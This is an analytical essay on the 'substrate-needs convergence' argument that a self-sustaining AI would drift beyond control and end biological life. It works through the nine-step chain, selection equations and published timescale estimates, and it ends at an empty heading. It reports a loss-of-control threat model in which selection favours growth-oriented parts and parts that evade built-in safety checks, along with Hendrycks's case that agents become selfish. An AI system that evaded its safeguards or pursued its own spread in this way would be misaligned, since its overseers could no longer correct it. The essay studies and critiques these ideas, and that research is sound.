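# How fast self-sustaining AI would evolve, and whether eventual loss of control justifies a permanent ban

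## The argument that self-sustaining AI would evolve beyond control

Self-sustaining AI is a hypothetical machine system that maintains, repairs and reproduces all its parts, including its hardware and energy supply, without people. A small group of writers argues that selection, the process behind biological evolution, would change any such system until it made the Earth unliveable for humans and other organisms, whatever goals its makers had given it. They call this argument substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material that a mind or program runs on. In their view, the machines would end up creating the conditions their material requires, and living things could not survive those conditions.

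The argument comes from Forrest Landry, a researcher and philosopher. Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp, a programme for research projects on AI risk, has explained it to other researchers in a series of posts since 2023. Will Petillo condensed it into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), and Ellen checked the text for accuracy. Petillo aimed only to show that the argument is plausible and took no position on whether it is true.

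### What would count as self-sustaining

Ellen calls such a system "fully autonomous AI" in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (2025). To qualify, the system must keep learning, and what it learns must keep it in existence even with no human or other organism left to help. It would therefore have to run the mines, refineries, chip cleanrooms, power stations and data centres that its hardware depends on.

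No present AI system is self-sustaining. People dig the ore, make the chips and run the grid behind every AI model now in use, and a program that rewrites its own code or copies itself to another server still depends on them. Ellen does not expect a fully autonomous AI within the next few years, because getting machinery to work unattended takes a lot of tinkering, which human workers would do first and hand over gradually. He also reports Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never build one, because the supply chains would cost too much, an owner cannot lay off machines in a downturn, and people handle odd cases well and maintain themselves.

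Some warnings about evolving AI concern systems that may not be self-sustaining. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI capable of Darwinian evolution could emerge very soon. Programs that compete for survival on computers that people build and power would fit that description.

### Selection, and two meanings of "drift"

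Selection is the process by which variants that cause their own survival or copying become more common. For example, when a drug kills most of the bacteria in an infection, the few that happen to carry a protective difference survive and produce the next generation, so the drug works less well the next time. This happens without any planning by the bacteria. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) illustrates how hard selection is to beat by noting that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

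Natural selection does not require genes. TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* describes platforms that keep and refine the algorithms that hold people's attention and discontinue the rest, so the most addictive ones survive. A variant here is any differing piece of code, set of model weights (the learned numbers inside an AI model) or hardware configuration that can persist or be copied.

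Selection-driven drift is the gradual change of a system's behaviour away from its original aims because selection favours other behaviour. It differs from what biologists call "genetic drift", which is change by luck and has no preferred direction. If someone spills half a dish of bacteria down the sink, the share of resistant bacteria in what remains may go up or down, but not because of their resistance. Landry and Ellen hold that the changes in AI would add up towards one outcome, and they think selection would supply that direction.

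Substrate-needs convergence also differs from instrumental convergence, a better-known argument about AI risk. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a system with almost any goal will pursue similar intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because they help it reach that goal. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen writes that instrumental convergence comes from planning inside the machine, while substrate-needs convergence comes from outside that planning. The parts that remain are those whose effects happen to keep them in existence, whether or not the machine intends or notices this.

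### Why one machine counts as a population

Selection works on populations, but people often imagine an advanced AI as a single agent. A reader of Ellen's 2025 essay asked what it could mean for one entity to evolve, since selection seems to require competitors that die out.

Ellen's answer starts from the fact that hardware breaks down. A machine that lasts must replace each part every so many years, and its existing parts must make the replacements. These parts differ slightly in software and physical layout, and some of the differences help a part get maintained or copied more than others. The parts therefore meet the conditions for selection, since they persist, vary, and leave unequal numbers of successors. In this picture, a kind of chip or a stretch of code dies out when the system stops reproducing it, which can happen even if the whole machine has no rival.

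Ellen therefore extends the word "code" to include hardware. In a factory without people, the arrangement of the current equipment influences what equipment the factory makes next, so a physical quirk can pass to later machines much as a line of software can. He grants that this population is unusual. Animals in a herd can mostly survive without any particular neighbour, but a chip is useless without its power supply, its cooling and the other chips around it. Information also moves between parts so fast that it is hard to say where one agent stops and another begins.

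He argues that anyone who denies that evolution would occur must suppose that not one of quadrillions of variants ever gains any advantage. This establishes that there would be some selection, but not how strong it would be or whether the winning variants would do any harm. For example, a cooling fan that lasts a year longer than the others has an advantage but is harmless.

### The nine steps

In paraphrase, Petillo's chain runs as follows.

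1. Every system, however capable, can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings only to a limited extent.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even it cannot foresee.
3. Among those effects, some of its parts will come to act in more growth-oriented ways than the system intended.
4. Selection favours the growth-oriented parts over parts that serve the original goals.
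5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that do not serve their own persistence and spread as efficiently as possible therefore give way, in growing proportion, to parts that do.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
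9. The AI therefore expands, and in the long run destroys all biological life as a side-effect, whatever values it began with.

**Limits to control (steps 1, 2 and 5).** Sensors are noisy and detect only a fraction of what is happening, and models leave things out. An AI that acts on the whole world must track more interacting parts and more feedback than one that acts on a small piece of it, so Petillo expects its errors to grow with its reach. Few engineers would dispute these premises, but they still build reliable machines despite such limits.

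Step 5 is the much stronger claim that an AI would need more control to keep its values than any type of system can have. Petillo calls this a difference in kind, which more computing power could not close, and compares two physical systems to support it. The atoms in a box of gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so a simple law predicts the pressure. When three bodies orbit one another under gravity, any small error in measuring their positions grows exponentially until the forecast is worthless. A self-sustaining AI can keep its own effects in bounds if the world it has to manage resembles the gas, but its forecasts fail if that world resembles the three bodies. Petillo offers the comparison as an aid to intuition, and it bears more directly on prediction than on control, since a system that keeps measuring and correcting may not need to predict far ahead.

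Ellen also argues that more intelligence requires more components, and that the number of ways components can interact with each other and their surroundings grows faster than the number of components. On this view, as an AI becomes more intelligent, its side effects grow faster than its ability to control them. In an earlier post, *The Control Problem* (2023), he compares the hope of controlling such a system to the search for perpetual motion, a problem people worked on for a long time before finding it had no solution.

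**Selection for growth (steps 3, 4 and 6).** New variants could come from sources such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit, code learned from new data, a slightly different assembly of hardware, or old components connected in a new way. Most would be useless or harmful and would vanish. The system's own safeguards would suppress others, but some would get through. Petillo compares them to cancer cells, most of which the immune system destroys. He explicitly leaves aside whether an AI would do better or worse than the immune system.

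That omission matters because the comparison could favour either side. An AI might police its parts far more thoroughly than a body does. But Petillo notes that growth-oriented parts might make the whole machine better at maintaining itself. Ellen's example of a tiny organism redirecting the behaviour of a far more capable one is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that removes a rat's fear of the smell of cats, so that a cat eats the rat and the parasite reaches its next host. But he thinks this comparison is too favourable to humans. In his view, variants that help the hardware spread would help the machine, while the safety rules people had built in would burden it, like a faulty immune system that kills useful gut bacteria. Selection would then work against the safeguards. It would also favour whatever they failed to detect, since anything they caught would no longer be there to copy.

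According to step 4, it is also true that the more a part is directed at growth, the faster it spreads. Petillo expects new aims to be added to the old ones at first and to replace them later.

**Incompatible physical needs (steps 7 to 9).** Growth alone would not kill anyone if machines and organisms thrived under the same conditions. Ellen gives the example of temperature. Making a silicon chip involves melting material at more than 1,400 °C, which would burn a human body, and the finished chip computes best when cold enough to freeze one. Roman Yen's lay summary of Landry's work, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, puts the usual range of carbon reactions at −100 to 500 °C and that of silica reactions at 500 to 3,000 °C. It adds that organisms need oxygen and water, which rust machines. Yen also says that nothing in the living world can eat or decompose silicon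 machinery, but that the machinery could take atoms that living things use.

Chip factories already keep lethal heat and chemicals behind walls close to towns, so a conflict between what machine production needs and what people need does not by itself make the planet unliveable. The danger comes from combining that conflict with unlimited growth. According to Yen, Landry accepts that a barrier between machines and living things would protect life, but argues that it would have to be perfect forever, that only the machines could maintain it, and that humans could offer them nothing in return, including labour and ideas. A commenter replied that the last point just restates the ordinary AI safety problem of building a machine that cares about people without getting anything in return. Petillo avoids this objection by supposing that the machine cares about people at first, then asking whether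 that would last.

Petillo considers the objection that human industry has not destroyed nature either. He answers that people depend on the living world, so damage to it harms them and gives them a reason to stop, which a machine on a different substrate would lack. Another commenter, writing under Ellen's post, suggests that a friendly AI could put its industry on other planets or switch to a different material. Ellen answers that any standardised hardware, whatever its material, would have needs unlike ours, and that it is unsound to assume an AI introduced on Earth would stop using the Earth's resources.

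### The unproved step

Most of the disagreement is about step 5, the claim that more control is needed than is possible. Commenters on Petillo's post called it the main crux, and Ellen agreed. If an AI can correct its own errors as fast as selection produces them, growth-oriented parts never accumulate and the clash of physical needs does no harm. Petillo concedes that the conclusion fails without step 5.

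He also writes that proving it is beyond the scope of the post. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen gave none, replying that there was no point in moving on to how the reasoning is formalised until readers grasped the shape of the argument. The material may be that hard to convey, but outsiders are left with no proof to check.

Ellen was more specific in a call for collaborators, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*. He wrote that Landry had formalised the reasoning in computer programs and his own analytical language, which other researchers could not readily follow, and that nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation. The project's aim was to construct one with the researcher Anders Sandberg, using a simplified model. "Hashiness" is the degree to which a program mixes up its inputs, so that the only way to learn what it will do is to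 run it. Sandberg proposed to represent both the AI and its controller as functions with a given complexity and hashiness, and to ask when the controller can still hold the AI to a desired output. Ellen promised at least one draft paper by the following April. It would cover only the failure of control, leaving for later work the further claim that uncontrolled effects converge on the extinction of organic life.

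In June 2025 Sandberg and Landry were among the researchers due at a *Limits to Control Workshop* at the University of Louisville. The reading list on the *Limits to Control Workshop* page of HΩ, one of the organisers, still listed two formal papers as forthcoming: one on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, and one on a logical framework by Richard Everheart. It is unclear whether either has since come out, and no published proof of step 5 appears to have followed. Without one, the step rests on analogy and informal reasoning.

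### The conclusion its holders draw

Petillo presents the policy conclusion as an addition to what AI safety researchers already ask for. In his account, the usual approach has four requirements. Developers must know how to instil goals in an AI reliably, and how to select goals whose results they would accept. Those goals must be acceptable to humanity as a whole. Finally, people must use the safe systems, without reckless or malicious developers displacing them with unsafe ones. Substrate-needs convergence adds a fifth requirement, that systems that are safe at first remain safe at scale and over the long term. According to the theory, there is no chance of meeting it.

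Ellen would accept a sound guarantee, rather than certainty, that the chance of an AI causing human extinction stays below some low ceiling over the long term, for which he suggests 500 years. He claims that nobody can give even that. The introduction to the sequence of posts titled *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it. Petillo's recommendation depends on how hard safety is. If it is easy, governments should leave the market alone; if it is hard but achievable, people should look for solutions and perhaps slow development to gain time; if it is impossible or unreasonably difficult, they should try to stop development.

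None of these writers expects the first self-sustaining AI to be safe. Petillo explained in the comments that he assumed initial alignment, meaning that the AI's goals suit humanity at the start, only for the sake of argument. An unaligned AI, he said, would probably kill everyone even if it never evolved. The theory is meant to show that initial alignment would not be enough to keep humanity safe.

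If an AI did start out safe, the main question would be how long it would stay safe. One commenter supposed that the proofs were correct but relied on infinite time, in which everything possible happens. Petillo replied that the arguments he was summarising do not assume infinite time, and Ellen has written of "at most hundreds of years". Another reader remarked that the second law of thermodynamics also makes human extinction inevitable, and that nobody should say so without mentioning the timescale. How fast would selection change a self-sustaining AI? And if loss of control is certain in the end, does that mean people should never build one?

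## What sets the speed of selection

Biologists began to calculate the speed of selection in the 1920s, and their equations apply to any population under selection, including one made of machine parts. The speed depends on five quantities: the supply of new variants, the accuracy of copying, the size of a variant's advantage, the size of the population and the length of a generation. No self-sustaining AI exists, so nobody can measure these quantities for one, but the equations show how much each would matter.

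### How a favourable variant spreads

The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional advantage per generation of one variant over the rest. If carriers of a gene have on average 1.03 times as many children as everyone else, s is 0.03. In a self-sustaining AI, a chip layout would have the same advantage if the factories made 103 successors to chips with that layout for every 100 successors to an equal number of rival chips.

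Let p be the variant's share of the population and t the time in generations. Then

dp/dt = s p(1 − p)

The variant's share grows in proportion to its current size, because existing copies produce the new ones, and in proportion to its rivals' share, because it can grow only by replacing them. While the variant is rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and the share grows by about 3% of its current size each generation. Growth slows once few rivals remain, so the share follows an S-shaped curve. *Robust Estimation of Recent Effective Population Size from Number of Independent Origins* (Khatri and Burt, 2019) uses this equation with a small extra term for new mutations, and its simulated populations follow the curve closely.

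Solving the equation shows that a variant with a starting share p₀ reaches one half after ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/s generations, or about ln(1/p₀)/s when p₀ is small. If s = 0.03 and the starting share is one in a million, this takes about ln(1,000,000)/0.03 ≈ 13.8/0.03 ≈ 460 generations.

How long that lasts depends on the generation time, the time one round of copying or replacement takes. In machines, this could range from seconds for software to years for hardware.

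| Generation time | Variant reaches 1% | Reaches one half | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (in generations) | 307 | 460 | 614 |
| Five-year hardware cycle | 1,500 years | 2,300 years | 3,100 years |
| One week | 6 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| One hour | 13 days | 19 days | 26 days |

The variant is hard to notice for most of its climb. It stays below 0.1% for the first half of the 460 generations and below 1% until generation 307, so until then a random sample of a hundred parts would contain, on average, less than one carrier. On a weekly cycle, the variant takes almost six years to reach 1% and another three to reach 50%. Similarly, Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, estimates that in fruit flies a gene with an advantage of 0.2% takes about 20,000 generations to spread through the population and spends about 35% of that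 time at a share of 10% or less. An inspector who knew which variant to look for could search for it directly, but Petillo's chain concerns variants that nobody foresaw.

Because the formula divides by s, an advantage of 0.3% takes ten times as long as one of 3%, or about 4,600 generations. The starting share matters much less because the time depends only on its logarithm. A variant that begins at one in a billion needs 690 generations, only 50% more than one that begins at one in a million. The total time is also proportional to the generation time, and a five-year cycle is about 44,000 times as long as an hourly one. Once a variant is established, estimates of how fast it spreads therefore depend mostly on guesses about its advantage and the generation time.

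### Getting a foothold

The smooth curve does not describe a variant with only a few copies. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* distinguishes an early stage, when chance can eliminate the variant, from a later one, when its growth is predictable. Even a beneficial gene disappears if the only animal carrying it happens to leave no young.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a single new variant with advantage s survives the early stage with a probability of about 2s. With s = 0.03, about 6% of such variants survive and chance eliminates the rest. Khatri and Burt estimate that a variant is safe from chance loss at about 1/(2s) copies, here 17. In a population of a billion, one in a million is a thousand copies, so chance loss can be ignored in the example above.

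The 2s rule holds only for small advantages. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations that each started with one copy of a variant in a population of 250,000 and ran until the variant had died out or become universal. Over 200,000 runs for each value of s, the share in which the variant survived followed 2s when s was small and fell below it as s grew. A comment in the discussion thread *seq rerun evolutions are stupid but work anyways* gives a fuller formula, which in a large population comes to 1 − e^(−2s). For an advantage of 50%, this formula gives a 63% chance of survival, while the 2s rule gives 100%.

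A variant's survival also depends on how evenly a population copies its members. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the general form of the rule, in which the chance of survival is 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. That variance is close to 1 in the standard model. Software is copied far less evenly, since some programs go onto millions of machines while most never leave the computer they were written on. If the variance were 100, a variant with a 3% advantage would survive six times in ten thousand. Luck might therefore eliminate even more good variants among programs than among animals.

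With losses that heavy, the speed of selection depends greatly on how often new variants arise. If each of N individuals has a chance μ of producing the variant in a given generation, Nμ new copies appear per generation and 2Nμs of them survive. In a population of a million, with μ at one in 100 million, a new copy appears about once in 100 generations and one that survives about once in 1,700. That wait is several times longer than the 460-generation climb. In a population of a billion, a surviving copy appears roughly every second generation, so the wait hardly matters. The variant then has several separate origins, as Khatri and Burt find for a gene in malaria mosquitoes, and wiping out the descendants of one origin would not stop the others. A large population therefore speeds up selection mainly by producing more variants.

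Copying errors create new variants but also damage ones that already work. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the letters of DNA, so an error rate of one in 100 million introduces about 30 errors per copy. Digital copying makes far fewer errors, so a population of machines would need other sources of variation. Critics of the evolution argument regard this low error rate as a barrier.

*The effects of linkage on comparative estimators of selection* explains that favourable variants mostly spread one after another when they are scarce. When they are common, they compete, and a good variant can lose to a better one. In Stephan's fruit-fly example, about 20 other favourable variants could arise on the same chromosome while the first is spreading, about seven of them early enough to interfere. Combining variants reduces this competition. Stephan considers two variants with advantages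 of 10% and 20% in a population of 20,000. If the second arises in a carrier of the first, the pair spreads in about 100 generations, while the weaker one alone would take 198.

### Yudkowsky's case that evolution is slow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, used these equations in November 2007 to argue that evolution is a very poor designer. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he calculated that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. His formula, 2 ln(N)/s, gives the time a gene takes to spread from a single copy to nearly the whole population, which is twice the time it takes to reach half. In a population of a million, a gene with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years for humans at 25 years per generation.

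In his account, genes spread slowly because nothing else helps them. He imagines Henry Ford having to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 cars, and repeat this until he has built a million cars. In reality, investors could give Ford capital and competitors could imitate him. But if snakes evolve a better venom, foxes and lions gain nothing from it.

Adaptations with several parts take longer, since each part must become common before the next is much use. Yudkowsky supposes that gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A. While 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of surviving is one in a thousand. In practice, B cannot spread until A has, which takes about a thousand generations, and a gene that depends on B cannot spread until B has. By contrast, a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent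 parts in an afternoon and post the code online for anyone to use.

His post the next day, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, adds a cap on what a population can gain per generation. One bit of selection rules out half the possibilities. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, one in eight survives, which amounts to three bits. Yudkowsky puts mammals at roughly one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection.

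He later added a warning to the post that a simulation he wrote did not give the expected results. He gave up his calculation of how much information a genome can hold but kept the general idea of a speed limit. Readers later traced the error to the fact that one death can remove several harmful mutations at once, and they left open whether the one-bit limit needs extra assumptions. Even if the limit is right, it depends on how many offspring a mammal can lose without the population shrinking. Trying a million variants of a program and keeping one applies about 20 bits of selection in a single round.

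Yudkowsky was comparing animals with human engineers and made no estimate for evolving machines. Applied to a self-sustaining AI, his argument suggests that deliberate redesign would be so much faster than selection that selection would hardly matter. One commenter objected that hundreds of rounds of testing are no obstacle if each round takes few enough resources. Yudkowsky said that genetic algorithms, which are programs that breed and select candidate solutions, could match people on small problems but failed on larger ones because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Reducing the resources needed for each generation would therefore help a simple variant spread faster, but a complicated one would still be hard to find.

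### Ellen's reply

In his 2025 essay on AI and evolution, Ellen objects that this calculation assumes random mutation, inheritance only from parent to offspring, and a constant advantage. He thinks all three assumptions fail for machines. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), he says it is a mistake to expect machines to evolve slowly because animals did.

**New variants from learning.** A random change to something that works usually breaks it. Ellen points out that large organisms have evolved copying error rates of only about one in 100 million per base, while rates of one in a million and above occur only in viruses and other tiny, fast-breeding forms. Bacteria also take in stretches of DNA that have already proved useful in other bacteria, which works better than random change. An AI that keeps learning would likewise reuse pieces of code that had already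 worked in many settings, and it would compute new code from its existing code and what it observes. More of its variants would therefore function, and it could assemble combinations that, in Yudkowsky's account, genes take thousands of generations to build up.

This increases the supply of variants, but the argument for eventual loss of control depends on variants that spread at the expense of the system's original goals. A learning process directed by those goals would mostly produce variants that serve them. Ellen answers that code often does something different when its surroundings change, so code learned for one purpose can later spread because of another effect. That is plausible, but the rate depends on the proportion of harmful variants, which remains unknown.

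**Copying between existing machines.** Biologists call the movement of genes between living individuals horizontal transfer. Software normally spreads this way, since a program can pass to an existing computer on another continent in seconds. Hardware has a milder form of the same advantage, because a factory can swap one part without replacing the whole machine. Horizontal transfer shortens the generation time in the growth equation, which moves a variant from the top of the table towards the bottom.

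It can also bypass the equation. If a central system detects that a piece of code works well and installs it everywhere, the code goes from one copy to universal use in a single round. But someone or something has to choose to install it, and that decision can be checked. The variants that most worry Ellen spread without any such decision, and they would have to spread less directly.

**Changing advantages.** A single value for a gene's advantage, such as 3%, leaves out how that advantage varies with circumstances. Ellen's example is the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects its carrier against malaria, but two copies cause a severe blood disease, and the protection is worth nothing where there is no malaria. He adds that a gene can be a slight burden for many generations and then be the only thing that saves its carriers in a drought.

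The mathematics still applies when an advantage varies, and the variation sometimes speeds up selection. According to *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, a variant that suits only certain conditions has a much better chance of spreading if it arises just as those conditions begin. Once a variant is common, however, its gains and losses add up over time. If it gains 3% in half of all generations and loses 3% in the other half, it makes no net progress. Landry and Ellen predict sustained change in one direction, so they need an advantage that favours growth on average over a long period, whatever happens from year to year.

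Ellen has good reasons to reject the biological timescale. He argues that self-sustaining AI would have shorter generations and a larger supply of variants. But his objections are not enough to derive a selection coefficient, and the time a variant takes to spread is inversely proportional to that coefficient.

### Hendrycks on the number of generations

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also expects fast selection, but among AI agents that need not be self-sustaining. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes agents that companies and armies build, adapt to their own uses and copy from one another. Hendrycks expects selection to make these agents selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

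Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, not the number of years. A human generation takes decades, and a child shares only half of each parent's genome. An AI could copy itself exactly and then edit the copy like any other program. He supposes that it might do this hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions or billions of generations could pass within one human lifetime. At a thousand generations an hour, the variant with a 3% advantage would make up half of its population in 28 minutes.

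Hendrycks also cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that populations adapt at a rate proportional to their variation. The factor p(1 − p) in the growth equation reflects the same idea for a single variant, since it is largest when half the population has the variant. Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary a lot because different users will give them different goals and constraints. He concludes that a few hours of adaptation by an AI could match hundreds of thousands of years of biological evolution.

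Hendrycks introduces the rate of editing in a story he labels hypothetical, and he gives neither a measurement of it nor a selection coefficient. An edit is also not the same as a generation, because selection can act only after variants have performed differently and left different numbers of copies. Some differences take a long time to show. If a piece of control code makes a cooling pump last twelve years instead of ten, a thousand edits an hour will not reveal the advantage any sooner, unless the system can predict it by simulation or an accelerated test. Web browsers, Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, show this delay. Developers patch them weekly, but users took years to abandon Internet Explorer, and Microsoft retired it only in 2022.

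### Fast code and slow factories

In substrate-needs convergence, people die because machines have altered the physical environment, which copying a file does not do by itself. Copying is also limited by hardware. Once every suitable chip holds a variant, variants can spread further only if more chips are made, which requires ore, refineries, factories and power stations. Yudkowsky's picture of Henry Ford fits this stage well. A machine system could send the plans for a better factory everywhere in a second, but it would still have to build each new factory from what the old ones produced.

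Industrial growth can therefore be much slower than the spread of code. If a self-sustaining AI doubled its mines, factories and power supply every five years, a thousandfold expansion would take ten doublings, or fifty years, even if its code had spread in an afternoon. With a doubling every year, it would take ten years. Both doubling times are illustrations, and limits on ore or energy might slow a real system further.

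Hardware variants would spread more slowly than code variants, because a new physical layout becomes common only as factories replace old parts. Ellen suggests that machines might reproduce hardware configurations within days, which may be possible for chips in a fully automated factory. But a power station or a mine can stay in use for decades, and with a generation of 30 years the 460-generation climb would take about 14,000 years. Expansion could be much faster, because a system can build more of the same equipment without waiting for one design to displace another.

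A self-sustaining AI would thus have many generation times at once, and the one that matters depends on where the harmful variant is. The most dangerous case may be a software variant that changes how existing machinery runs. Suppose some control code saves power by no longer cleaning a refinery's exhaust. If that saving leads the system to copy the code, the code spreads at the speed of software and takes effect in every existing refinery. The damage depends on how much industry the machines control. A small self-sustaining colony would have to grow, perhaps for decades, before it could do great harm, while a system that already ran most of the world's industry could do so without building anything new.

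## Published estimates of how long the drift would take

The published estimates for selection-driven drift come from a handful of posts, comments and interviews. They range from two or three human generations to longer than the remaining life of the Sun, and none appears to be based on a measured or calculated rate of selection.

The estimates also cover different periods. Some start today and include the decades in which people hand their work over to machines, while others start when machines can do without people. Some end when machines dominate the economy, and others end when the last human dies.

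### Ellen's "at most hundreds of years"

Ellen gives his estimate in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*. He starts from the history of life. He writes that organic life needed at least 3.4 billion years to evolve, and to produce a society that could kill people everywhere on Earth. When a reader asked how fast the process would run in machines, Ellen called this figure an initial upper bound and said it was slightly less than the time left before the Sun explodes. (Astronomers expect the Sun to swell rather than explode, in about 5 billion years, and to make the Earth too hot for life in about one billion.)

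He then gives four reasons why self-sustaining AI would need much less time.

1. **Inherited abilities.** The AI would start with abilities taken over from people through training data and engineers' designs, including ways to kill at scale. Selection could repurpose these without having to evolve them first.
2. **Faster copying.** Code spreads between machines in milliseconds, while ideas take hours to spread between people. Factories could reproduce hardware within weeks, while a human generation takes decades.
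3. **Faster learning and action.** Hardware takes in information and acts on it faster than a human body can, so its effects on the world would grow faster.
4. **Larger steps.** People already live in roughly the environment they need, so they change it in small steps. Present conditions on Earth are far from ideal for machines, so Ellen expects machines to evolve to change the world in much larger steps.

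Ellen says these factors compound, because an AI that can do more is better at maintaining and multiplying its parts, and more parts let it do more. He concludes that this shortens the time to human extinction to "at most hundreds of years".

Ellen's starting figure of "at least 3.4 billion years" cannot support the estimate he bases on it. It comes from a single history, and people could only have observed a history that produced people. He also uses it as a maximum for AI, although "at least" makes it a minimum for life on Earth. The figure also measures a different process, since it is the time life took to get from microbes to a species capable of destroying itself, whereas the question about AI is how long a capable system's safeguards would hold. Bad safeguards might fail in a week, and nothing in the fossil record rules out good ones lasting longer than the Earth.

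Ellen's point about inherited abilities makes the starting figure irrelevant. If the machines begin with everything that evolution and human history have produced, the 3.4 billion years have already passed. Selection would only need time to turn those abilities to other ends, and the history of life provides no estimate of how long that would take.

The claim that the factors compound has a similar gap, because Ellen does not say how large each one is. Getting from 3.4 billion years to 500 requires dividing by 6.8 million, or by four factors of about 50 each. His comparisons for copying speed give very different results. An hour is 3.6 million times as long as a millisecond, and dividing 3.4 billion years by that gives about 940 years. Twenty years is about 520 times as long as two weeks, and dividing by that gives 6.5 million years. So the answer depends on whether the harmful change is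 in software or in hardware. Neither ratio fits well, since for most of those 3.4 billion years life on Earth was microbial, and many microbes can reproduce within hours.

The argument about larger steps is partly plausible. A population far from its best conditions has more room for big improvements, but it also has further to go. Ellen's footnote also exempts mines, refineries, cleanrooms and cooled server racks, where machines already have the conditions they need. An AI could meet many of its needs by building more of these. That would still be dangerous if it never stopped building, but the speed would then depend on industrial growth far more than on the size of each evolutionary step.

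The growth equation at least shows how large an advantage Ellen's figure requires. If a harmful variant starts as one part in a million and makes up half the population after 500 years, its advantage must average about 2.8% a year, after subtracting the effect of the system's safeguards. Many genes have had advantages of that size. Ellen's figure still needs evidence that a growth-oriented variant would keep one for five centuries inside a system designed to remove it.

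Ellen writes that calculating the rate is "above my paygrade" and that the subject deserves a longer post. Anders Sandberg, the researcher with whom Ellen had hoped to formalise the argument, had also asked how fast the drift would happen. Landry wanted to go through his reasoning with Sandberg at the Limits to Control Workshop, but Ellen says they got distracted by other discussions.

Another commenter asked Ellen whether there was an order of magnitude, such as a thousand, a million or a billion years, over which drift must occur whatever the machine is made of. The commenter also imagined that, if drift were inevitable, a well-meaning AI could schedule its own destruction and leave people a way to create a fresh copy. Whether that would work depends on how long drift takes. A restart every 50 years might prevent most of the drift if it took 500 years, but would be useless if it took five.

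### The waste-heat argument

Ellen supports his estimate with a trend he calls simple and observable. He writes that the energy used by technology has followed an exponential curve fairly closely for about 1,000 years and will probably follow a similar one for the next 500. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so if use keeps growing, he writes, the Earth's surface will be hotter than the melting point of lead in less than 400 years.

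The physics is sound and the sum is easy to redo. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, and to keep a steady temperature it must radiate as much energy as it receives. The power radiated by a surface rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature T:

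power per square metre = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

Lead melts at 327 °C, or about 601 kelvin, and a surface that hot radiates about 7,400 watts per square metre. Sunlight would supply 240 watts of that, and energy use would have to supply the rest, about 180,000 times what it supplies now. If energy use grows at a yearly rate g, reaching that level takes ln(180,000)/ln(1 + g) years. At 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by about ten every century, it takes 12.1/0.0227, or roughly 530 years. The atmosphere traps some of the outgoing heat, which shortens this by about 20 years if the effect stays at its present strength. Ellen's figure of 400 years therefore requires growth of about 3% a year.

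Neither rate can have held for the past thousand years, as running the same growth backwards shows.

| Yearly growth | World energy use 1,000 years ago, if growth was constant | Lead melts after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 billion watts | 1,200 years |
| 1.5% | 7 million watts | 810 years |
| 2.3% | 2,700 watts | 530 years |
| 3% | 3 watts | 410 years |

If humanity's power use had grown 3% a year for the past thousand years, it would have started below the output of a single candle. But about 300 million people were alive then, burning wood and working animals. If each used 300 watts, growth has averaged about 0.5% a year since, and at that pace it would take more than 2,000 years for lead to melt. Growth has sped up since the Industrial Revolution, so the lower long-run average does not rule out 3% in future, but growth over the past thousand years has been too uneven to extrapolate.

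Even a correct extrapolation would not measure selection. Ellen says that the trend holds regardless of what the technology looks like or how it works, so it would lead to the same end even if nobody ever built a self-sustaining AI. Past growth also doesn't show how fast such an AI would expand. Lead would melt in under 90 years if the AI doubled its energy use every five years, starting from the world's present total, but would never melt if the AI's owners or its own goals limited it to a fixed supply.

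Melting lead would take about 30 times as much power as all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Most of that power would have to come from nuclear energy or from sunlight collected in space, because panels on the ground mainly redirect sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. People would be in danger long before lead melted, since at 2.3% growth, waste heat alone would warm the surface by about 10 °C after some 300 years. Machines would also have a reason to stop before that point, because ordinary chips stop working reliably well below 200 °C, but they could tolerate temperatures that would kill every human. To that extent, the heat argument illustrates Landry and Ellen's point that machines and organisms need different conditions, but it doesn't show when selection would push machines past the temperatures humans can survive.

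Ellen's post gives two timescales for the heat. The first is 400 years, but he then writes that the collapse will come after the lifetime of anyone now alive but not beyond "some 50 generations or so", which is 1,250 years at 25 years per generation. He may have meant the larger number as a loose outer limit. However, a limit of 1,250 years is compatible with energy growth of only 1% a year, and it is too long to support the claim of "at most hundreds of years".

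### Landry's figures

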